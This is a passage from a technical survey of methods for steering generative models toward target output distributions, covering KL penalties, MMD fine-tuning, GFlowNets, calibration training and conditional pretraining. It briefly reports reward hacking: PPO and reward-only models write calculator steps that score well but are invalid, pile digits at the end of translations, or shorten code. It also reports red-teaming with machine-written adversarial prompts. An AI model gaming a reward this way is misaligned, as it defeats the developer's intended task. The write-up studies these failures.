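The proposal produces x with probability q(x), so dividing by q(x) makes each sequence's expected weight in the update proportional to P(x). Reward maximisation doesn't divide by q(x), so it favours sequences that the model already produces often.

This is distributional policy gradient, an existing algorithm. In its simplest form, the proposal q is always the base model, which works badly for rare properties. About one GPT-2 sample in 10,000 contains the word "Vampire", so a batch of 2,048 samples usually has none, and samples without the word have zero weight. Khalifa and colleagues made the proposal adaptive. At intervals, the algorithm estimates KL(p*‖π) and KL(p*‖q) from the weighted samples, and if the trained model π is closer to the target p* than q is, it becomes the new proposal. Later batches contain more useful samples as a result. In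 tests with "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", the adaptive version converged much faster, and its advantage was greater for rarer words.

### Words, topics and sentiment

Khalifa and colleagues first tested hard requirements, for which reward-based methods are an obvious alternative. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, in 17 experiments. Nine required a particular word, ranging from "US", which appeared in 7 of 1,000 samples from the original model, to "amusing", which appeared in 6 of 100,000. Four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics. The other four required text that a classifier labeled positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

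They compared the method with three others. One maximised the reward φ(x) alone, another maximised P(x) itself, and the third used the KL-penalised objective of Ziegler and colleagues. The differences are clearest in 10,000 samples from each model trained to write very positive text:

| Method | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | Varied sequences full of repetition, such as "beautiful beautiful quality" |
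| Maximise P(x) | One fluent sentence, 10,000 times |
| Reward with a KL penalty | One fluent sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times |
| Distributional control | Fluent sentences, with no repeats among the published examples |

Across the 17 experiments, distributional control stayed closest to GPT-2, had the best diversity scores overall, and steadily reduced the forward KL from the target. The KL-penalised method met the constraints slightly more often, but in 5 experiments its samples were mostly repeats.

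In theory, the KL penalty should have prevented this collapse, because the tilted target keeps the relative probabilities of all very positive texts. Part of the cause may be that Khalifa and colleagues had the program adjust β to hold the divergence from GPT-2 at 6 nats. A property that more than about 1 in 400 base samples have can be imposed with less than 6 nats, so for such properties the program would keep lowering β until the penalty was too weak to matter. This probably applies to some of the sentiment constraints, so the comparison makes KL penalties look worse than a well-chosen fixed β would have.

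With distributional control, the average share of samples that met the constraint was still rising when training stopped, but had not reached 100%. To find out whether the algorithm was at fault, Khalifa and colleagues generated a million sequences from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". These are true samples from the target distribution, which is GPT-2's distribution conditioned on containing that word. They held out 500 and used the rest for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model that best predicted the held-out sequences produced "amazing" only 56% of the time. Further training increased this share but worsened predictions of the held-out sequences, suggesting that the model was memorising its training examples.

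So even when trained on samples from the exact target, a small model may not learn the look-ahead that the constraint requires. But the training set had only about 4,100 examples, and more data might have raised the share.

### Half of the biographies

To test constraints on shares, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies and used the result as their base model. Of the biographies it generated, 7.4% were about women, compared with 18.6% in English Wikipedia. They counted pronouns to identify biographies of women and looked for words such as "singer" or "chemist" to identify professions. The last four rows of the table combine a hard requirement on profession with a target of 50% women.

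| Experiment | Before | Wanted | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once: | | | |
| – science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| – art | about 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| – business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| – sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Sports only / women | 17.5% / 7.4% | 100% / 50% | 92.9% / 31.9% |
| Art only / women | 11.4% / 7.4% | 100% / 50% | 88.6% / 36.6% |
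| Business and politics only / women | 10.1% / 7.4% | 100% / 50% | 82.4% / 37.7% |
| Science only / women | 1.2% / 7.4% | 100% / 50% | 74.7% / 28.8% |

Every share that started far from its target moved about half of the way or more, but the increases all fell short. The rarest category, science, fell furthest short. Part of the error may come from the first step, fitting λ, which Khalifa and colleagues stopped when the squared error fell below 0.01. With one constraint, this tolerance accepts a λ whose target distribution has only 40% women, which could explain up to 10 of the 13 missing percentage points in the first experiment. A stricter tolerance would add almost no computation, since fitting λ requires no training of the language model.

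These shares also don't show whether the biographies of women kept their relative probabilities.

### A separate target for each prompt

The method so far trains a model to generate text without a prompt, but most uses of language models start from one, such as a sentence to translate. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) extends distributional policy gradient to generation from prompts. Each prompt c has its own target distribution, proportional to p0(x|c)·b(x,c), and a single model learns to approximate all of them by minimising the forward KL averaged over prompts.

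The main complication with many prompts is that the constant Z differs from one prompt to the next. With a single target, Z scales every training step equally, so the algorithm can leave it out. But if 50% of the base model's outputs meet the requirement for one prompt and 0.5% for another, the first prompt has 100 times as much influence on training as the second unless the algorithm corrects for Z. Korbak and colleagues estimate each prompt's Z from a batch of samples for that prompt and divide by it.

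They tested this on three tasks. In the first, a small translation model had to write numbers in digits, so that "two cats" became "2 chats" instead of "deux chats". The share of translations that followed this rule rose from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. A model trained on reward alone learned to add all the digits at the end of each translation, and quality collapsed. A KL-penalised model stayed so close to the original that it hardly learned the rule.

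In the second task, news summaries had to name at least four people, places or organisations, all of which appeared in the article. The fine-tuned model mentioned more names, and a larger proportion of them were correct. Its summaries also became more like those written by people, although it saw no human-written summaries during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on reward alone produced summaries full of irrelevant or invented names.

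The third task was to complete Python functions. The share that compiled rose from about 40% to 65%, and the functions kept their original length and complexity. The model trained with reward alone wrote shorter functions, which have fewer places for errors, while the KL-penalised model wrote long, repetitive ones.

In all three tasks, the new method kept the frequencies of individual tokens close to the original model's, including those of rare tokens. This is good evidence against collapse, although a model can match token frequencies without matching the probabilities of whole texts. Leaving out the correction for Z did the most harm in translation and summarisation. In the compilation task it made little difference, because Z varied less between functions. About 30% of translations and 35% of functions still failed the requirement after training. (Later work replaced forward KL with a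 family of divergences that lets a developer give up some variety for a higher success rate, which the section on Lean proofs describes.)

### Penalising the gap

Smith and colleagues presented a more general method at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It works for any generative model that can produce samples and calculate their probabilities, including models of images and protein structures. The method has two versions.

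The first version, the relax loss, penalises the gap between the model's averages and the desired ones:

‖E[φ(x)] − μ‖² + β KL(π‖p0)

The average is over samples from π. If m is the current average of a feature and μ is its target, reducing the squared gap has the same gradient as maximizing a reward of 2(μ − m) per unit of the feature. This reward changes during training. It is large when the share is far too low, shrinks as the share approaches the target, and becomes negative above it.

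Because the reward disappears at the target, the KL term always keeps the model slightly short of it. At the optimum, the tilt is λ = 2(μ − m)/β. In the example that starts from 10% and aims for 50%, the optimal share is about 41% with β = 0.1, 49% with β = 0.01, and 49.9% with β = 0.001. For small β, the shortfall is roughly proportional to β. The developer doesn't have to estimate λ in advance but must try several values of β.

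The second version, the reward loss, first fits λ from base-model samples, much as Khalifa and colleagues do. It then minimises reverse KL from the resulting target. This is the KL-penalised objective with λ·φ(x) as the reward and β = 1. The method requires no search over β, but the fit can fail. For example, if no sample is about a woman, no weights can bring the share of women to 50%. With many constraints, the samples must also cover the right combinations of features. In simulations with 100,000 samples, Smith and colleagues found that the fit usually had no solution with more than about 30 constraints.

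In these simulations, the relax loss removed most of the error even with 1,000 constraints, but the excess divergence from the base model grew in proportion to the number of constraints. Rare properties were difficult for both versions. When the task was to halve the probability of a type of output, both removed 80–90% of the error if the type made up 1% of base samples, but only about half if it made up 0.1%. Each batch had 100 samples, so most batches contained no example of the 0.1% type. Larger batches would probably help.

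### Proteins, animals and lawyers

Proteins are chains whose segments often fold into helices or flat strands. The protein structure models Genie 2 and ESM3-open generate few proteins with many strands, partly because their usual settings reduce randomness during generation to make the structures more plausible.

Smith and colleagues wanted generated proteins to have the same mix of helices and strands as natural ones. They set 99 constraints, each fixing the share of proteins whose helix and strand contents were both below given thresholds. This was the most constraints they used outside their simulations, which had hundreds. The relax loss reduced the distance from the natural mix almost fivefold for Genie 2 and about twofold for ESM3-open.

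Fine-tuning made more of the generated proteins fail a check of whether they could plausibly exist, but the increase was small compared with that from using more randomness instead. More randomness also made Genie 2's proteins more varied, but 74% of them failed, compared with 14% after fine-tuning. For ESM3-open, 97% failed with more randomness. The reward loss could handle only 15 of the 99 constraints. It reduced the distance by a factor of 2 for Genie 2 and 1.6 for ESM3-open, and its Genie 2 proteins failed less often than those from the relax loss.

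In an image model, the relax loss brought the outputs closer to the target shares but more clearly reduced their quality. When a model of animal faces generated wild animals, about 36% were lions and fewer than 7% were foxes or wolves. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned it to generate six species in equal shares. Making the shares equal would have required moving about 31% of the probability to different species before fine-tuning, and about 10% afterwards. But some of the new images blended several animals, and about 8% showed animals outside the wild category. A standard measure of the distance from real images worsened from 15.9 to 21.0. The reward loss kept the model close to the original but did not reduce the imbalance.

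The language experiment used Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, to write children's stories about people in various professions. Only 18% of its stories about lawyers featured a woman, although women made up 41% of American lawyers in 2024. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The relax loss removed up to 94% of the imbalance. The method of Khalifa and colleagues removed about 81%, and the reward loss did slightly better at the same distance from the original model.

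The relax loss moved the model farther, but the average difference in log-probability was still below 0.01 nats per token, and the researchers saw no decline in the quality of the stories. Constraining the shares on some prompts doesn't guarantee the same shares on similar ones. Of six professions left out of the fine-tuning, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced.

### Matching whole distributions

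A model can match the average of a feature without matching its distribution. If half of a set of proteins consist entirely of helices and the other half have none, the average helix content is 50%, but a model could match that average by making every protein exactly 50% helix. The 99 constraints on proteins avoid this problem by dividing the range of each feature into steps. However, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes the approach impractical for more than about three features.

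*Finetuning Generative Models to Match Feature Distributions* (2026), also presented at ICML, introduces a method that compares samples directly. Diamant and Trippe (2026), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning*, describe it in detail. The developer supplies example features from the desired distribution and a kernel k(u,v), a function that measures how similar two sets of features are. The training loss is a KL penalty plus the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

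MMD² = E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(y,t)] + E[k(t,t′)]

Here y and y′ are the features of two samples from the model, and t and t′ are two examples from the target. The last term is constant. Training therefore makes an output more probable if it resembles the target examples and less probable if it resembles the model's other outputs, which discourages collapse.

The kernel determines which differences between the two distributions affect MMD². If k(u,v) is the product of u and v, MMD² equals the squared difference between the averages, and the method reduces to the relax loss. Diamant and Trippe mostly use a kernel based on distance, for which MMD² is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the helix example, MMD² is zero with the product kernel and 0.25 with the distance kernel.

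On Genie 2, this method's error in the mix of helices and strands was about half that of the relax loss with 99 constraints. It also improved a DNA model, where the goal was to match the predicted activity of real regulatory sequences in different cell types.

The most informative test used a base model trained on 1.3 million drug-like molecules and a target set of only 174 antibiotics. Diamant and Trippe described molecules in three ways: by the small groups of atoms they contain, by the overall framework of their rings and links, and by 11 general properties such as weight. The table compares models that all diverge from the base model by 25 nats. A lower MMD² means a closer match to the antibiotics, and the values are comparable only within a column.

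| Model | Atom groups | Framework | General properties | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.036 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 87% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the 174 molecules | 0.007 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 67% |
| Average of atom groups | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 92% |
| Kernel on atom groups | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.15 | 95% |
| Kernel on framework | 0.038 | 0.028 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Kernel on general properties | 0.024 | 0.13 | 0.027 | 96% |

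Each kernel model outperformed every other model on the features it was trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning came close on atom groups and general properties, but a third of its molecules were chemically impossible. The kernel method avoided this because it assigned every impossible molecule a default set of features that differed from those of real antibiotics, so training discouraged such molecules. More than 98% of the molecules from the kernel runs were distinct.

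The other columns show how much depends on the choice of features. The model that matched frameworks was no closer to the antibiotics in atom groups or general properties than the base model was. Outside the chosen features, only the KL penalty keeps the model near its original distribution, and a divergence of 25 nats means it did so weakly. Conditioning the base model on a property that one in 70 billion of its samples has would produce the same divergence. Without knowing the smallest divergence that would match the features, one can't tell how much of the 25 nats was unavoidable.

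Diamant and Trippe also tried reducing the weight of the first term in MMD², the one that pushes the model's outputs apart. This improved the match on proteins further, but it changes the distribution that training aims for. They derived the change for features that fall into separate categories. If the target shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, halving the weight moves the optimum to 60%, 40% and 0%, so even a perfectly trained model would never produce outputs in the rarest category.

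## Random numbers: a test in which the right distribution is known

A language model asked for a uniformly random whole number from 0 to 100 should give each number with probability 1/101. Researchers can therefore compare the model's output distribution directly with the correct one, instead of relying on partial measures such as token frequencies. The base model's distribution is not uniform, so a method that preserved the base model's relative probabilities would fail the test.

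### Valid numbers in the wrong proportions

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, tried this on an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The numbers it generated were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. If that figure is in nats, the model's output was about as concentrated as an even choice among three or four numbers. The researchers suggest that the instruction tuning may have caused some of the skew. Another possible cause is the training text, in which numbers that start with 1 are unusually common.

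They then fine-tuned the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and penalized outputs that were not numbers in the range. Most of its outputs were now valid, but across 512,000 samples the distribution was still highly skewed.

Reinforcement learning of this kind follows the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise it fastest:

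∇E[r(x)] = Σ r(x) ∇π(x)

Suppose the model writes only valid numbers and each earns a reward of 1. The right-hand side is then the gradient of the total probability of all valid numbers. That total is already 1, so its gradient is zero.

The updates from individual samples cancel out. Say the model gives each number a score, turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way, and writes 7 a fifth of the time. Each time it writes 7, the update raises the score of 7 by 0.8 units. Each time it writes another number, the update lowers the score of 7 by 0.2 units. The average change is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The same calculation gives zero for a number that the model writes once in a thousand samples, so nothing moves the two toward equal frequency. While some outputs are still invalid, training favours the valid numbers that are already common, as it favoured AB over BB in the two-token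 example. (A KL penalty wouldn't remove the skew either, since it favours the original proportions.)

### Making probability proportional to reward

Hu and colleagues instead trained the model as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. This training aims to produce each output with probability proportional to a positive score R(x), rather than to produce the highest-scoring outputs. If every number from 0 to 100 has the same score, the target distribution is uniform. If R(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β), it is the tilted distribution.

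The training loss, subtrajectory balance, compares different beginnings of the same sequence. Let u be one beginning, v a longer one, and w the tokens that lead from u to v. The loss for the sequence is a sum over all such pairs:

L = Σ { log [ R(u) · π(w|u) · π(stop|v) / (R(v) · π(stop|u)) ] }²

R(u) and R(v) are the scores the two beginnings would get as complete outputs. π(w|u) is the probability that the model continues from u to v, and π(stop|u) and π(stop|v) are the probabilities that it stops at u and at v. Once the model has written u, it outputs exactly u with probability π(stop|u), and exactly v with probability π(w|u) · π(stop|v). When the ratio of these two probabilities equals the ratio of the two scores, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

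Suppose the model writes numbers digit by digit and has written 4. It can stop there or add a digit to make any number from 40 to 49. A uniform choice makes these 11 outcomes equally likely, so the model should stop with probability 1/11 and write 2 with probability 1/11. Suppose it stops half the time and writes 2 only 5% of the time. If it always stops after 42, the fraction for 4 and 42 is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the model produces 42 a tenth as often as 4, although their scores are equal. The term in the loss is (ln 0.1)² = 5.3, and training reduces it by making 42 more probable relative to 4.

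One of the beginnings is always the empty sequence, which links all outputs to each other. If the loss is zero for every sequence, every output has the same ratio of probability to score, 1/Z, which the algorithm never has to calculate. Every beginning must have a positive score, so outputs that should never occur get a very small score instead of zero.

The loss also lets the model learn from sequences it did not produce. Expected reward is an average over the model's own samples, so samples from elsewhere need a correction. Subtrajectory balance needs no such correction, because an exact solution satisfies its condition for every sequence, whatever the source. The other source only has to give every sequence some chance of appearing. Hu and colleagues mixed samples from the current model, samples from the same model at a different temperature (a setting that controls how random its choices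 are), and stored samples from earlier in training. A number that the model almost never generates can therefore still appear in training. The choice of samples still matters in practice, because a model that can't satisfy the condition for every sequence at once will fit the sequences that appear most often in training.

After this training, the divergence from uniform fell from 3.37 to 0.0000975. If the researchers calculated the lower figure from their 512,000 samples, it is about as low as could be expected, because the same number of samples from a perfectly uniform source would show an average divergence of about 100/(2 × 512,000) = 0.0000977.

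The experiment isn't evidence against reinforcement learning in general. For text, subtrajectory balance is equivalent to an earlier loss from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards a model for spreading its probability over many outputs. The uniform numbers came from training toward an explicit target distribution, which the λ method for biographies also uses.

Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised fine-tuning would have worked here too, because anyone can generate uniform random integers as training examples. GFlowNet training is meant for cases where one can score an output but can't sample from the target. In one such case, GPT-J had to solve addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time. The target was the original model's distribution over solution steps, given the problem and its correct answer. On problems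 with five numbers, longer than any in training, GPT-J got 41% right after GFlowNet training, compared with 13% after supervised fine-tuning and 6% after PPO. The PPO model had learned to write steps that scored well but weren't valid uses of the calculator. These accuracy figures don't show how closely the solutions matched the target distribution.

### Training on distributions directly

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, used supervised training to test whether teaching a model to sample from some distributions improves its sampling from others. Their prompts ask for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, such as a Gaussian with a certain mean and spread. They trained on 24 types of distribution and kept 12 for testing, including some with several separate peaks. "Calibration"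 in their title means that the model's output probabilities match the requested distribution, not that its confidence matches its accuracy.

They compared two versions of Calibration Fine-Tuning. The soft-target version lists the possible answers, rounded to a fixed number of decimals, with their correct probabilities, and arranges them in a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. The correct probability of a token is the total probability of the answers that continue with it, divided by the total for all answers still possible. In the digit example, this gives the 1/11 for stopping after 4. This calculation provides the look-ahead that exact conditioning needs, and a program can do it here because the list of answers is finite. Training then minimises the forward KL from these probabilities to the model's at each step of a randomly drawn answer.

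The hard-target version draws an answer from the correct distribution and trains the model to predict it, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. One answer carries much less information than the full set of probabilities, so this version used 32 draws per prompt and about ten times as many training steps as the soft-target version. On four A100 processors, the median run took about 2 minutes with soft targets and 18 with hard ones.

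The researchers tested 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families. They measured error as the average distance a model's numbers would have to move to match the correct distribution, divided by that distribution's width. The table shows four of the models. Each cell lists the results for the original model, soft targets and hard targets, in that order.

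| Model | Error on new types of distribution | Different answers in 100 open requests | School mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.36 / 0.18 / 0.17 | 23 / 39 / 30 | 69% / 48% / 68% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.25 / 0.10 / 0.12 | 11 / 49 / 36 | 86% / 90% / 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 7 / 32 / 21 | 90% / 89% / 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.64 / 0.15 / 0.11 | 36 / 73 / 77 | 62% / 2% / 3% |

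Across the 12 models, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four, even though the models had never trained on these types of distribution. Better formatting doesn't explain this, because the researchers calculated the error only from valid numbers. Over 95% of the original Qwen3 14B's answers were already valid, yet its error fell by more than half. An error of 0.10 is still much worse than GPT-J's near-perfect result on uniform integers, where GPT-J was tested on the same distribution it had trained on.

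A higher sampling temperature was no substitute. It flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so an answer that the model wrongly ranks low stays less probable than one it ranks high. At a temperature of 3, no model produced more than 30% valid answers.

### What carried over to words, and what it cost

The training used only numbers, but it also changed how the models answered requests such as "Name a random city". Before training, Gemma 3 27B gave one of its four most common cities 74% of the time. This fell to 15% with soft targets and 24% with hard ones. Variety rose significantly in 8 of the 12 models, and fell in the smallest Qwen3 model and both Llama models.

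Nobody has defined the correct distribution for a random city, so greater variety doesn't prove better sampling. Weekdays are a clearer test, since each should come up about 14% of the time. Qwen3 14B's share of Wednesdays fell from 80% to about 40%, which is a large improvement but still far above 14%. Some of the extra variety was also wrong. For example, the hard-target version of GPT-OSS suggested a "Chevrolet Ford Explorer" when asked for the best car to buy in 2023.

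Baldelli and colleagues retrained four models with about ten times as many soft-target steps. The error on new types of distribution stayed about the same, but the variety of answers to open requests fell to roughly the level of the hard-target models or below. The broader answers seen after shorter training therefore seem to be partly a side effect of that brevity, not a skill that improves along with sampling numbers.

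The main loss was in arithmetic, and its size varied greatly between models. GPT-OSS almost completely lost the ability to solve school mathematics problems, while Qwen3 14B showed no measurable decline on the 100 test problems. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers, with no reasoning before them, made the models answer too briefly. GPT-OSS also had trouble with format. Only 21% of the medical multiple-choice questions it wrote were usable after soft-target training, compared with 100% before.

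Predictions of ordinary text stayed as good or improved in 11 of the 12 models with soft targets and in 10 with hard targets, which rules out a general flattening of the models' probabilities. The distribution may still have changed on other prompts, and it did in at least one case, where GPT-OSS's arithmetic collapsed.

Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that when someone can write down the distribution, a random-number generator is exact and takes less compute. Training is more useful when nobody can list the valid answers in advance. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a summary of the project, gives the example of synthetic training data, where one model's lack of variety could pass to models trained on its outputs.

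### Gender, race and sentiment under repeated prompting

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (ACL 2026) applied the same kind of test to social attributes in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. They repeatedly asked four models to supply a gender, race or sentiment for someone in a given occupation, and compared each answer's share with a target. For gender, the target was either an even split or the real shares in British or American employment statistics. The table gives the average error in the shares for Qwen2.5 7B.

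| Method | Gender, real UK shares | Gender, even (UK) | Race, even | Sentiment, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about shares | 0.132 | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.405 |
| Target shares stated in the prompt | 0.209 | 0.331 | 0.240 | 0.444 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.364 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.144 | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.162 |
| Steering tokens | 0.093 | 0.046 | 0.111 | 0.114 |

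Stating the target shares in the prompt increased the average error for all four models. Each response is independent, so a model can't count how many women it has already produced. To reach 50%, it has to produce a woman with probability 0.5 each time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. With an even gender target, its error was 0.500 for every model, the largest possible, because the model always gave any one occupation the same gender. This collapse probably came from how the training runs went rather than from the objective itself, although Jiang and colleagues attribute it to DPO making a model converge on a single best response. Half of their pairs preferred a man and half a woman, and the DPO loss for such balanced pairs is lowest when the model keeps the proportions of its reference model.

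Supervised fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions worked much better, as Hu and colleagues' caveat would suggest. Jiang and colleagues improved on it by training the model to generate a steering token for an attribute, such as "male" or "female", and then a matching response. One loss term minimises the forward KL from the target shares to the probabilities of these tokens, and another trains the model to match its response to the token. The error of 0.046 for an even gender split is close to what chance alone would produce, since 100 tosses of a fair coin miss an even split by 0.04 on average. The training had little effect on general abilities, including school mathematics, in the two Qwen models they checked.

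The steering tokens failed to control gender when the models wrote stories about a day in someone's working life. With an even target, the errors stayed between 0.31 and 0.38, about the same as without training, although control of sentiment improved. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer texts. But Smith and colleagues' relax loss largely overcame these associations in Gemma 2's stories.

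## Labelled training text: conditioning on a property

Jiang and colleagues' steering tokens are labels that come before the text they describe. Developers can label a model's whole training set the same way. They label each text according to whether it has the property, train the model to predict the text that follows each label, and then begin generation with the label they want. Training requires no reward and no samples from the model.

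### Why the good label gives the conditioned target

Suppose a program writes "good" in front of every training text with the property and "bad" in front of the rest. Let p0 be the distribution of the unlabelled texts, which a perfectly trained base model would match, and let Z be the share of good ones. The texts that follow the good label then have the distribution

p(x | good) = p0(x) b(x) / Z

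This is exactly the conditioned target, so a model that has perfectly learned the labelled data samples from that target whenever it starts from the good label. In the two-token example, 300 of 1,000 training texts would have the good label, of which 200 would be AB and 100 would be BB, so the model writes AB two thirds of the time after that label.

The model also learns the look-ahead that exact conditioning requires. The label comes before the first token but depends on the last one, so the model must learn which beginnings tend to lead to success to predict the first token well. Ordinary next-token training teaches this because the good texts start with A and B in the right proportions.

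On good texts, training minimises the forward KL from the target, which penalises the model for dropping a rare kind of good text. The model also retains the rest of the original distribution, p0. If it chooses the label itself, writing "good" with probability Z, its texts follow p0.

Some labels come from an uncertain judge, who marks text x as good with probability g(x). Then g(x) replaces b(x) in the formula, and the result is a tilted target with log g(x) in place of r(x)/β.

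### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared labels with four other ways of using feedback during pretraining. They trained models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of web text and other documents or of Python code. There were three tasks:

- **Toxicity.** A classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be offensive. The cut-off for a good label was strict, at a probability of about 0.0006.
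- **Personal data.** A sentence was bad if a detector found any names, addresses, phone numbers or similar details in it.
- **Code style.** A line was bad if it broke any rule of PEP8, the Python style guide.

Labelling individual sentences or lines worked much better than labelling whole documents. The table shows how the five methods compared with ordinary pretraining.

| Method | Treatment of bad text | Result |
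|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Labels it | Much less unwanted content, with the best overall trade-off |
| Filtering | Drops documents with poor average scores and repeats the rest | Least or second-least unwanted content, but the largest loss of general ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Large improvement on toxicity, small on the other tasks |
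| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | Slight improvement, with reduced general ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below expectation | Slight improvement, with reduced general ability |

The average toxicity score of the models' samples was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. It was still falling when training ended.

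Filtering and labelling aim for the same distribution if they use the same cut-off on the same units of text. But filtering discards documents that also contain grammar, facts and useful code, while labelling lets the model learn from them.

Reward-weighted regression probably gave weak results for a simpler reason, which is that it reduced the weight of undesirable sentences too little. It multiplies each sentence's loss by exp(r/β). On toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used β = 1 with rewards between −1 and 0, so a sentence that the classifier was certain was toxic still had 37% of the weight of a harmless one. For personal data, they used β = 10, and the reward was minus the number of personal details per character, so one email address in a 100-character sentence reduced its weight by only 0.1%.

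### What happened to general ability and variety

Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by estimating the forward KL from GPT-3 to each model, using 4,096 GPT-3 samples. For code, they used OpenAI's Codex as the reference. On the toxicity task, conditional training had the lowest toxicity score and the lowest KL of the five methods. On the other two tasks, no other method did better on both measures.

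Conditional training also matched or slightly exceeded ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, and came close to it on language-understanding tests after further fine-tuning. It did worse at solving programming problems. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining on those, and only when the models had 100 attempts per problem.

The divergence from GPT-3 is a poor measure of preservation. GPT-3 sometimes writes toxic text, which the conditioned target excludes, so a model that matched the target perfectly would have an infinite divergence from GPT-3. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours models trained like GPT-3. They found that labels somewhat reduced the variety of words, without causing collapse. Some reduction is expected because the target lacks the bad text, but they didn't measure how much to expect.

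They also departed from exact conditioning when generating text. For toxicity and personal data, they put a good label only at the start of each sample and stopped the model from writing any more labels. Later sentences therefore had no label, although 99% of the training sentences had one.

Putting a good label before every sentence wouldn't give the exact target either. Suppose a text has two sentences, and two openings, A and B, are equally likely and both good. A good sentence follows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. In the conditioned target, 90% of texts start with A. A model with sentence labels starts with A only 50% of the time, because the first label covers only the first sentence. Deleting forbidden tokens one step at a time causes the same error, but between tokens instead of sentences.

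### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tried adding labels partway through training. For personal data, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. Models given labels later were also trained on fewer labelled sentences, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more labels.

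Another language model then wrote prompts designed to provoke bad text and improved them over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal data, the model trained with labels throughout scored up to ten times better than the ordinary one, but its scores were still getting worse after ten rounds. A model that had learned p(x | good) perfectly would not have got worse, so the label's effect had not fully generalised to unusual prompts.

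### Prompts as conditions

A prompt is also a condition, since it fixes some of the tokens in a text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses "conditioning" for any way of producing a conditional version of the model's original distribution, including fine-tuning. Conditioning on an opening such as "Mary had a little" is easy, but an ending such as "happily ever after" requires look-ahead.

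Many properties, such as a story containing no violence, don't correspond to fixed tokens in known positions. A developer can write "this story contains no violence" as a heading, but the model then continues as texts with such a heading usually do, and some of those texts contain violence. In labelled training text, the heading always matches the labeller's judgement, so a developer can condition on the property with an ordinary prompt.

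Some labels already exist, such as a document's web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each document's address placed before its text. Starting generation with "en.wikipedia.org" reduced toxicity even in a model trained without addresses, but reduced it more in the model trained with them.

Fine-tuning can in principle impose any condition that a prompt can. If the reward is λ for each token that matches the prompt, the tilted target approaches the prompted distribution as λ grows. Fine-tuning can also impose conditions such as "no violence", as long as the base model gives some probability to texts that meet them. Even if a property is easy to define, neither fine-tuning nor labelling is guaranteed to produce texts that have it.

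For example, the property could be that a text starts with the two large primes whose product is a given 600-digit number. Anyone can check an answer with one multiplication. The conditioned target exists because the base model gives every string of digits some tiny probability. But the model might need more than 10^200 attempts to write the right digits by chance, so reinforcement learning would never receive a reward, and a labelled training set would contain no good examples unless someone already knew the primes.

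Less extreme properties can also be too rare. Korbak and colleagues' training set had about 166 million sentences, assuming an average of 20 tokens each. A property that occurs in one sentence per million would give the model only about 166 good examples.

Labels must also generalise as the developer intends. A label records the labeller's verdict, and conditioning on it makes everything that tends to accompany that verdict more likely. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning a model on Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is returning to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. The two models would continue the text very differently, though both satisfy the condition.

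### Labels in larger models

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data with a warning tag inserted at random positions in unsafe text. To generate a response, their search program extends several candidate texts one token at a time. At each step it discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next, and keeps the most probable of the others. The tag's probability is a rough estimate of whether a text is turning unsafe.

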